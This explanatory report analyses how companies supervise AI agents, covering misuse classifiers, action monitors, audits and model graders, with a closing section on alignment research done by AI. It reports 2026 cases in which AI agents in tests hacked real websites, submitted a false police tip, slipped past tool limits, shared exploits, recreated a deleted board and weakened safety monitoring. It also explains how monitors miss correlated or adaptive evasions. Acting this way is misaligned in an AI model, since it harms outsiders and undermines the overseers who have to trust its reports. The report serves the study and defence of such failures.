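*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends using software to make forbidden kinds of action unavailable to agents on shared platforms, instead of relying on a policy that prohibits them. For example, a company could block refunds above $500 unless a supervisor approves. The block would stop a $2,000 refund whether the agent had misplaced a decimal point or was trying to steal. It would not stop a hundred wrong refunds of $40, or a large refund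 split into several smaller ones, unless the company also limited the daily total.

A refund limit would not have helped Moffatt or Cursor's users either, because the harm came from what the bots told them. A company could instead make its agent quote the official policy word for word when a customer asks about refunds. That would prevent invented rules, provided the agent chose the right passage and it was up to date.

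Handover to a person catches cases that somebody, or some rule, recognises as difficult. If the agent decides when to ask for help, the result depends on how well it can tell which conversations it is likely to get wrong. In the example with 400 mistakes a day, suppose the agent hands its least confident 10% of conversations to staff, who handle them all correctly. If its confidence is no better than chance at predicting mistakes, this prevents 40 of them. If half of all mistakes fall in that 10%, it prevents 200. Staff handle 2,000 conversations a day in both cases.

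One agent in Princeton's table had 80.8% accuracy and a fairly good calibration score of 0.82, but its discrimination was 0.52, close to chance. Its confidence ratings would have been nearly useless for deciding which customers to send to a person. The agents in this research also rated their confidence only after finishing a task, whereas a working service would need the rating before the agent cancelled a ticket or paid a refund.

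Hsu and colleagues write that, for agents that ask for help when uncertain, "the handoff is where the risk resides". An employee who takes over in the middle of a dispute may not know what the agent has already promised. Staff who approve nearly everything may also stop looking closely, and Hsu and colleagues would count a record of automatic approvals as evidence against a claim that people are in control. A misaligned agent may not ask for help at all, so some handoffs should depend on facts that the agent can't easily change, such as the size of a refund or a customer's request to speak to a person.

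Sampled audits find repeated mistakes, including those that customers have no reason to report. Suppose reviewers read a random 200 of each day's 20,000 conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a particular wrong answer, the reviewers have an 18% chance of seeing it on a given day and a 99.8% chance of seeing it within 30 days. They can then correct the policy text or the agent's instructions, and look for other customers who got the same answer.

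Reviewers need to read the whole conversation as well as check the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that skips the identity check before changing a booking because the caller knows the booking reference. The caller is the right person, so the final database is correct, but a stranger who guessed the reference could have changed the booking too. AI reviewers need written rules for such cases, since four of the five models that graded CoworkerBench workdays without the checks missed more than half of the failures.

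Audits are much less useful against a single serious mistake. If the company audits a random 1% of conversations, a misaligned agent that leaks one customer's records in one conversation has a 99% chance of escaping review. Even if a reviewer finds the leak, the records have already been exposed. To prevent that kind of harm, the company has to restrict which records the agent can open or send.

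## Monitoring for misuse and misbehaviour

An audit that samples 1% of conversations will probably miss a single leak. An automated *monitor* can read every conversation and alert somebody or block whatever looks harmful. AI companies use two kinds. A *misuse classifier* screens users' requests and the model's answers, for example to stop somebody getting help with a biological weapon. An *agent monitor* checks an AI agent's actions, such as deleting files or uploading data, for misbehaviour. The agent may have made a mistake, have aims of its own or be following an outsider's instructions.

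Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misbehaviour are both high-repetition uses, because the monitor has to judge every exchange or action. But a monitor that watches the same offender repeatedly may need to catch them only once.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an AI company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its misuse classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

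| | Exchanges | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only 95 of about 10,100 alerts are true, a precision of just under 1%. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours to read them all and find a harmful exchange about once every nine hours.

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, its precision would still be about 1%. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. Adding a second check is often easier than lowering the rate that far. If the check kept 95% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alerts would remain, which a reviewer could read in 16 hours.

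Whether a precision of 1% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If the alert only triggers another automated check, a false alarm wastes a little computation. If the company closes an account after one alert, it could close about 105 innocent accounts for every guilty one.

Harmful cases can be much rarer than in this example. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Those four involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 380 working years to read them all.

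An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts that included the fourth. A monitor's published detection rate applies only to the material it checks.

### Screening users' requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. First, a *probe* performs a small calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the numbers the probe uses. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model reads and scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The system can tolerate false alarms from the probe because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

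The researchers tried the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Out of 10 million exchanges, that would be 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. If 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at most 2% of the 5,000 refusals could be correct.

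Detection is harder to measure, since nobody knows how many exchanges in real traffic were harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore paid people to try to get forbidden answers. In about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as a method that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The rate for the previous generation of classifiers was almost four times as high. These figures measure how hard it is to get past the system, but not what share of harmful requests it catches, so they can't be used in the precision formula.

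False alarms also affect some users much more than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Professional chemists may therefore get refusals far more often than average. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions.

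Cyberattacks are another difficult area because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes with language models that read each request. The table gives the results for their chosen probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
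| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Consulting a language model only when the probe was unsure worked better than using either alone. With Flash as the language model, this took about one-fiftieth of the computing needed to run Flash on everything.

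When setting the threshold for an alert, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate, because real attacks are very rare. Under this weighting, a missed attack can still count for far more than a false alarm. If 100 in 10 million requests are harmful, a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds about 100,000 false alarms, while the same rise in the miss rate adds one missed attack. A weight of ten then treats one missed attack as equal to about 10,000 false alarms.

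### Reviewing what agents do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a command that could do damage, a second model checks whether the user authorised it. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

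The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. A quick first check is designed to be overcautious, and a slower second check reviews whatever it flags.

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
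| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. This may be a good trade for routine work, but for irreversible actions a company might prefer to use the first check alone and accept the interruptions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

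OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can work freely inside a restricted environment, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times.

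In tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attempts by outsiders to hijack the agent. It also caught 96.1% of the cases in a harder monitoring benchmark. The first two tests used artificial cases. Anthropic's monitor missed real overeager actions at three times the rate it missed artificial data leaks, so OpenAI's detection rates could also be lower in real use. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer isn't designed to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

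People make poor monitors when nearly every alert is false, which weakens the obvious alternative of asking the user every time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which researchers replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

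Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than with their own code, but the gap is very large. Real users approve 97% of such requests, though most of those are probably safe. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

Staff who handle alerts can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring 2026, the company's automated checks were finding faulty training tasks faster than people could deal with them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false alarms. When only 1% of alerts are true, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 99% of the time. Even a true alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026,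 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but staff decided not to stop the test.

### Many small acts or one decisive act

A weak monitor can still be useful against repeated misconduct. Suppose a monitor catches only 10% of bad acts, and an agent commits 50 of them. If the monitor's chance of catching each act is independent of the others, its chance of catching at least one is

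$$1-0.9^{50}\approx 99.5\%.$$

This is pass@50 for the monitor, which has 50 attempts and needs one success. But if the agent can do serious harm with one act, such as copying a secret key to an outside server, the same monitor will miss it 90% of the time. So whether a 10% detection rate is good enough depends on how many times the agent has to misbehave to do that harm.

Catching one act may not be enough, even when an agent misbehaves repeatedly. On average, nine bad acts go through before this monitor first catches the agent. That may be tolerable if each act wastes a few dollars, but not if each one exposes a patient's medical records.

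Repetition also makes false alarms more likely. If the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions, an honest agent that takes 5,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of being flagged at least once. Counting alerts helps to distinguish a misbehaving agent from an honest one. The table compares an agent that commits 50 bad acts with one that takes 50 harmless actions.

| Rule for investigating | Chance of investigating the bad agent | Chance of investigating the honest one |
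|---|---|---|
| At least one alert | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| At least two alerts | 96.6% | 0.1% |

Waiting for a second alert avoids nearly all false accusations and reduces detection only slightly. But it would be a bad rule for a single decisive act, which can never produce a second alert. A company has to block such an act before it happens, either with a much stronger monitor or by denying the agent the access it would need.

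After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic introduced a monitor that can stop an action before it runs and end the task. Previously, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests.

### When monitors fail together

The 99.5% figure depends on the 50 chances being independent. Suppose instead that all 50 acts are of the same kind, and that the monitor always detects 10% of kinds and never detects the rest. It still catches 10% of bad acts on average, but its chance of catching this agent at least once falls from 99.5% to 10%. If the acts are of five unrelated kinds, the chance is 41%. A misaligned agent that knew which kinds the monitor misses could reduce the chance further.

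A second monitor adds little if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated monitor allowed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. This may be because some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

Monitors that work differently are more likely to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate language model were less closely related than scores from two language models. Pairing the probe with one language model also stopped more attacks than pairing the two language models, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

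A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can detect intentions that the agent's actions don't show, but it can also repeat the agent's mistakes. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation although it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning, and they would have missed this incident because they treated the same claim as true. A new monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

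Separate safeguards can also depend on the same setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of harmful exchanges and the recording of alerts. The setting affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 contractors. One mistake therefore removed both blocking and later review, which would normally be two chances to catch a harmful exchange.

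### Models as graders

Companies can also have a language model read an agent's completed work and judge whether the agent behaved acceptably. How well this works depends heavily on the instructions. Barres and colleagues had five models each read 446 simulated workdays three times and say whether the agent had handled the day well, without showing them the benchmark's list of things the agent had to do or avoid. Four of the five models objected to only 22–38% of the failed workdays.

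In 47% of the cases where a grader approved a failed workday, the grader's explanation didn't mention the problem. In another 39%, the grader described the forbidden act but judged it to be right. In the remaining 14%, the grader recognised the problem but let it pass.

On the two workdays when an agent offered an advertiser a new slot without the sales manager's approval, the five models approved the agent's conduct in all 30 readings. More readings by these models would probably not have helped, because the models, like the agent, wrongly treated the slot as the agent's to offer.

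Graders do much better with specific criteria. The benchmark's usual grader, which is given the list of criteria, agreed with human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 workdays. In all eight disagreements, it passed work that the reviewers failed. A list also can't cover misconduct its writers didn't think of.

### A randomised trial of AI in screening

Medicine has stronger evidence on AI in repeated screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each woman's X-rays in the group without AI. In the other group, software assigned the X-rays to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancer.

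| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support therefore increased detection without increasing false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' workload. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in readings, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

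The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Most of the improvement in detection came from finding more cancers at screening. Some of those might never have caused symptoms, so the higher detection rate doesn't by itself prove that women's health improved.

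These figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 6.4 cancers and raised about 15 false alarms per 1,000 women, a precision of 30%, compared with about 25% without AI. The false-alarm rate with AI was 15 times as high as in the example with 10 million exchanges, but the precision was about 30 times as high because cancer in this trial was roughly 800 times as common as harmful exchanges in the example.

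The trial could also count the cancers that screening missed, because most of them eventually cause symptoms and are diagnosed. A company seldom finds out when its misuse classifier misses a harmful exchange. It could still use a similar method by randomly assigning agent sessions to different monitors and comparing the damage that followed. This would work for deleted files and wrong payments, which somebody usually notices, but less well for a secret leak.

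### When the target can adapt

Tumours don't change their appearance in response to new software, so the trial's detection rate should hold for similar women screened in the same way, at least until the software or the X-ray equipment changes. The same is roughly true of an agent's ordinary errors, although a new version of the agent may make different ones.

But people who want forbidden help can learn from each refusal and share what works. Suppose, in the example with 10 million exchanges, one user finds a request that always gets past the classifier, and everyone else with a harmful purpose copies it. The detection rate falls from 95% to zero, but the number of alerts falls only from about 10,095 to 10,000. That drop is within normal random variation, so the company might not notice the change.

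Tests with fixed examples can make a monitor look better than it is. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 8.6% of short attack requests, but 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to get past safeguards. They write that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The results from Cunningham and colleagues are more informative because their paid testers could adapt, but a determined attacker may have more time than those testers did.

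Developers can adapt too. The AI safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic artificial attacks that had evaded Anthropic's agent monitor, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Companies therefore need to record when they measured a detection rate and keep measuring it with new attacks.

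Even testing with new attacks may not be enough for a misaligned agent, because the agent could behave well whenever it thinks it is being tested. Training can make this problem worse if it rewards a model for getting past the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses during training to avoid creating that incentive. An agent may also be able to interfere with the monitor. ABC News reported in October 2026 that two OpenAI agents had interfered with the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

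## Agents whose attempts affect the outside world

A search-and-filter use depends on being able to discard failed attempts. A rejected Lean proof has no lasting effect except a computing bill. An AI agent that can fill in forms, send messages or log in to other people's computers may also cause *side effects*, which are changes that an attempt makes in the world whether or not anyone keeps its result. Filtering the results can't undo these changes.

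The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, gives an everyday example that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it could not reverse the removal, even by cancelling the booking.

In 2026, AI companies found that the same thing had happened in their own tests and internal work, where failed attempts were supposed to be harmless.

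### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the actions into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
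- It used URL shorteners, services that create short web addresses redirecting to longer ones, to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The form was real, and the false tip went into the site's records, although a developer could easily regard each attempt as disposable in work where no single page matters much.

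The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The harm stayed small because of how the police site handled spam, which Anthropic could not have counted on.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence suits search-and-filter uses poorly, because they work best when an agent that can't complete a task fails and the next attempt begins. An agent that works around the restriction instead may do something harmful before the filter checks any result.

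Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Security tests that reached real targets

More serious cases came from "capture-the-flag" tests, in which an agent must retrieve a secret piece of data (the flag) from a simulated network. A computer can check a flag exactly, so the filter is about as good as a proof checker. Developers run such tests many thousands of times.

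The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September all happened in tests of this kind. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python users install software from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and rejecting a wrong flag afterwards would not have restored them.

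The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, as was then its standard practice for these tests. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to manipulate people who maintain software there.

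It is unclear whether these actions count as mistakes. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test set-up, because Claude kept writing that the internet it saw was simulated. It changed its view after re-running the models from midway through the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions would therefore have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

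A third model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. But it usually kept attacking in repeat runs, so a single run in which a model stops is weak evidence that it will stop in later runs.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had aims beyond solving the exercise. A misaligned model with other aims could use one attempt to plant malicious software and return an ordinary wrong answer. The filter would reject the answer but leave the software in place.

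### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes one in which an agent working on a health research task got into an Australian government website. The site, the Medicare Statistics Portal, holds data on the country's public health insurance. The agent accessed both public and non-public files there, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

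The breach happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) also reports that the breach may have extended to three other government systems.

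In another case, agents in an evaluation left messages for one another on strangers' websites, against their instructions. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares this more to spam than to hacking. Inside OpenAI, agents also left messages in a system for storing software packages, sharing exploits and credentials for weeks. According to Scientific American, the company rebuilt the system and deleted the message board, but the agents re-created it by another method.

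Discarding an attempt also does not remove the messages it left for later agents. If an agent leaves a stolen password where later agents can find it, they can still use the password after the first agent's answer is deleted.

According to ABC News, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why the two agents weakened its safety monitoring, but that this could be "benign" over-persistence.

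### How the risk grows with the number of attempts

Suppose each attempt has a probability q of causing a harmful side effect, independently of the others. The chance of at least one in k attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

The chance that at least one attempt causes harm follows the formula for pass@k, with harm in place of success. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a harmful side effect, 100 attempts have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. Keeping only the best result does not change these figures, because every attempt has already run.

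Most searches stop once they succeed, so the risk also depends on how hard the task is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and causes a harmful side effect with probability q, the chance of a harmful side effect by the time of the first success is approximately q/(p+q). In the table, q is again 0.1%.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of attempts | Chance of a harmful side effect |
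|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 91% |

A large search is most useful on hard problems, but it is also most likely to do harm along the way on those problems. The risk may be even higher than the table shows. Anthropic warns that when an agent can't complete a task, it will often look for other ways to do so, which makes it more likely to act outside the limits of the test. If so, q is higher on hard tasks than on easy ones.

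A company's average rate of incidents is a poor guide to q. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic's first review found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. That is about one run in 23,500, which would give 10,000 runs a 35% chance of at least one incident. But all the incidents occurred in tests from a single outside partner, and in one incident several runs attacked the same company. Runs without an open connection had far less opportunity to do harm. In AISI's tests, where the connection was open by design, the rate was 21%, which would give ten independent runs a 90% chance of at least one unauthorised action.

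When failures are correlated like this, the chance of any harm is lower than the formula gives, but the harm is greater when it occurs. On average, one attempt in 1,000 is still harmful.

A better-behaved model can still be likely to cause harm over repeated attempts. When Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At a 30% rate, ten independent attempts in such a scenario would have a 97% chance of including at least one harmful action. Ordinary rates should be much lower, because the scenarios were built to provoke the behaviour.

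### What each remedy costs the search

Developers can isolate the agent from the outside world, let it read but not change anything, or require a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. The table shows how each remedy would probably have worked in three of the cases above.

| Case | Isolation | Read-only access | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it if the reviewer is careful |
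| Removal from the gym's waiting list | Prevents it, but also the booking | Prevents it, but also the booking | Prevents it if the reviewer is careful, and allows the booking |
| Access to non-public Medicare files | Prevents it, but also the use of live data | Does not prevent it | Prevents it only if reading files needs approval |

*Isolation* takes almost no effort when everything the search needs fits inside the test environment, as it does for proofs and most program searches. An agent that has to research current events or use a real booking system can't work in isolation. Developers can build copies of websites for it, but this takes effort, and an agent that does well on a copy may fail on the real site.

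Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The failure was an open connection that nobody had noticed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated environment and then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped these incidents together although the failures were different. The failures need different remedies, because checking the settings would have caught the open connection but not the unknown vulnerability.

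Anthropic now asks its testing partners to follow practices that address both. Before every evaluation, the partners should check that the environment has no internet access by default. They should also confirm that the task has a solution and have the model try to break out, under close supervision and preferably inside a second isolated environment. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If a prompt instead claims that there is no internet and the model finds a connection, the model may be unsure whether what it sees is real.

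Much of this work doesn't grow with the number of attempts, so isolation suits large searches. In the earlier example, 1,000 attempts had a 63% chance of causing at least one harmful side effect. If isolation has a 1% chance of failing for the whole project and otherwise works perfectly, that 63% falls to about 0.6%. But a single fault exposes the outside world to all 1,000 attempts, and a capable misaligned model might look for such a fault.

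*Read-only access* lets a search use live information, but the agent can't try any step that sends or changes something. It might find a form and draft the answers but not learn whether the site would accept them. Software has to enforce the restriction. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. The restriction is also hard to make complete, because even a request for a web page can send information out. It also doesn't protect private data, because the harm is in reading it.

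*Approval* lets the agent do anything a person allows, but it takes up that person's time. If 1,000 attempts each need three approvals and each approval takes a minute, reviewing takes 50 hours. Requiring approval only for certain kinds of action reduces this time. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends requiring approval for code changes and external communications.

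Running many more attempts also offsets the protection that approval gives. A reviewer who blocks nine in ten harmful actions lowers the risk over 100 attempts from 9.5% to 1%, but over 1,000 attempts the risk rises back to 9.5%. The actual risk could be higher, since people grow less careful as they review more requests.

A developer can sometimes avoid most of these problems by separating the search from the action. An agent could compare 1,000 travel plans using a saved copy of the timetables, and a person could then approve the single booking for the best one. The search can still tolerate failures because only the booking affects the outside world. This doesn't work when the agent has to learn from how the real system responds, as it does when testing whether a live website has a security flaw.

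### Whether the effects were minor

Anthropic says the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. This seems fair on the evidence published so far. The false tip never reached a detective. Information Age reported in November 2026 that Albanese also called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, but the incident itself "completely unacceptable".

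The authorities objected more to how the companies had behaved than to the size of the damage. Philadelphia police said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and that companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times in October 2026. Albanese said OpenAI's disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

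Delay in telling people about harm matters more when an agent makes many attempts. If a company runs 500 attempts a day and one in 1,000 has a harmful side effect, about 40 attempts will have caused harm after 81 days. The people affected can't correct a false record or change a leaked password until somebody tells them.

Fortune (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two days. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so they would not necessarily have reached Philadelphia or Canberra any sooner. According to CTech, OpenAI acknowledged that its disclosure practices "need to expand" only after Reuters had reported on the messages OpenAI's agents left on other people's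 websites.

The public record may also leave out the worst cases. The research organisation METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. One of Anthropic's four known break-ins took place in January and came to light only in August.

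## Alignment research done by AI

*Alignment research* is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including how to stop AI companies' agents from breaking into other people's computers. AI agents already do some of this research. For example, they build test environments, run experiments and search other models' outputs for misbehaviour.

The work has several parts, and a bad attempt has very different consequences in each.

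| Part of the work | Example | What happens to a bad attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | List 100 ways to detect when a model is lying | The team drops it |
| Writing and running experiments | Build a lie detector and measure its accuracy | The code crashes or the score is low, and the agent tries again |
| Interpreting results | Decide whether a detector that catches lies about geography would catch lies about a model's aims | Later work may build on it before anyone notices |
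| Judging whether the next model is safe | Decide whether to release it | The company releases a dangerous model |

Proposing ideas and running experiments are similar to search tasks, in which an AI makes many attempts and only the good ones are kept. A team that wants a better lie detector needs one good idea out of 100, and the other 99 only waste some computing, provided the agents can't cause side effects. Judging the next model requires consistency, because the company acts on a single answer and may be unable to undo the result. It can't ask for 100 safety assessments and keep the most reassuring one. Interpreting results falls between the two, because another team can redo an analysis, but only if somebody suspects that it is wrong.

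### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The alignment researcher Jan Leike wrote about "crisp and fuzzy tasks" in November 2024 on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. As Bowkis and colleagues use the terms, a *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct. A *fuzzy task*, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

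Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people can easily recognize one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Extra reviewers can correct random mistakes but not systematic ones. If eleven reviewers judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, less often than a single reviewer.

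Research on making models more capable is mostly easier to supervise than alignment research, because a team can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers can't test an advanced model by giving it a real opportunity to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal.

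Even a crisp task can involve fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret an ambiguous answer.

### How honest research could reach a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next one. They assume that the agents doing the research are not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the plan could still end with the release of a misaligned model:

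1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. For a release to be safe, the estimate must show a low risk and also be accurate.
2. To produce the assessment, somebody has to judge what the substitute tests reveal about the model and then combine the results. Both are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.
3. If agents learn these tasks from flawed human judgements, their research will contain systematic errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss the same errors.
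4. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose such errors. In alignment, the practical failure could be a catastrophe.
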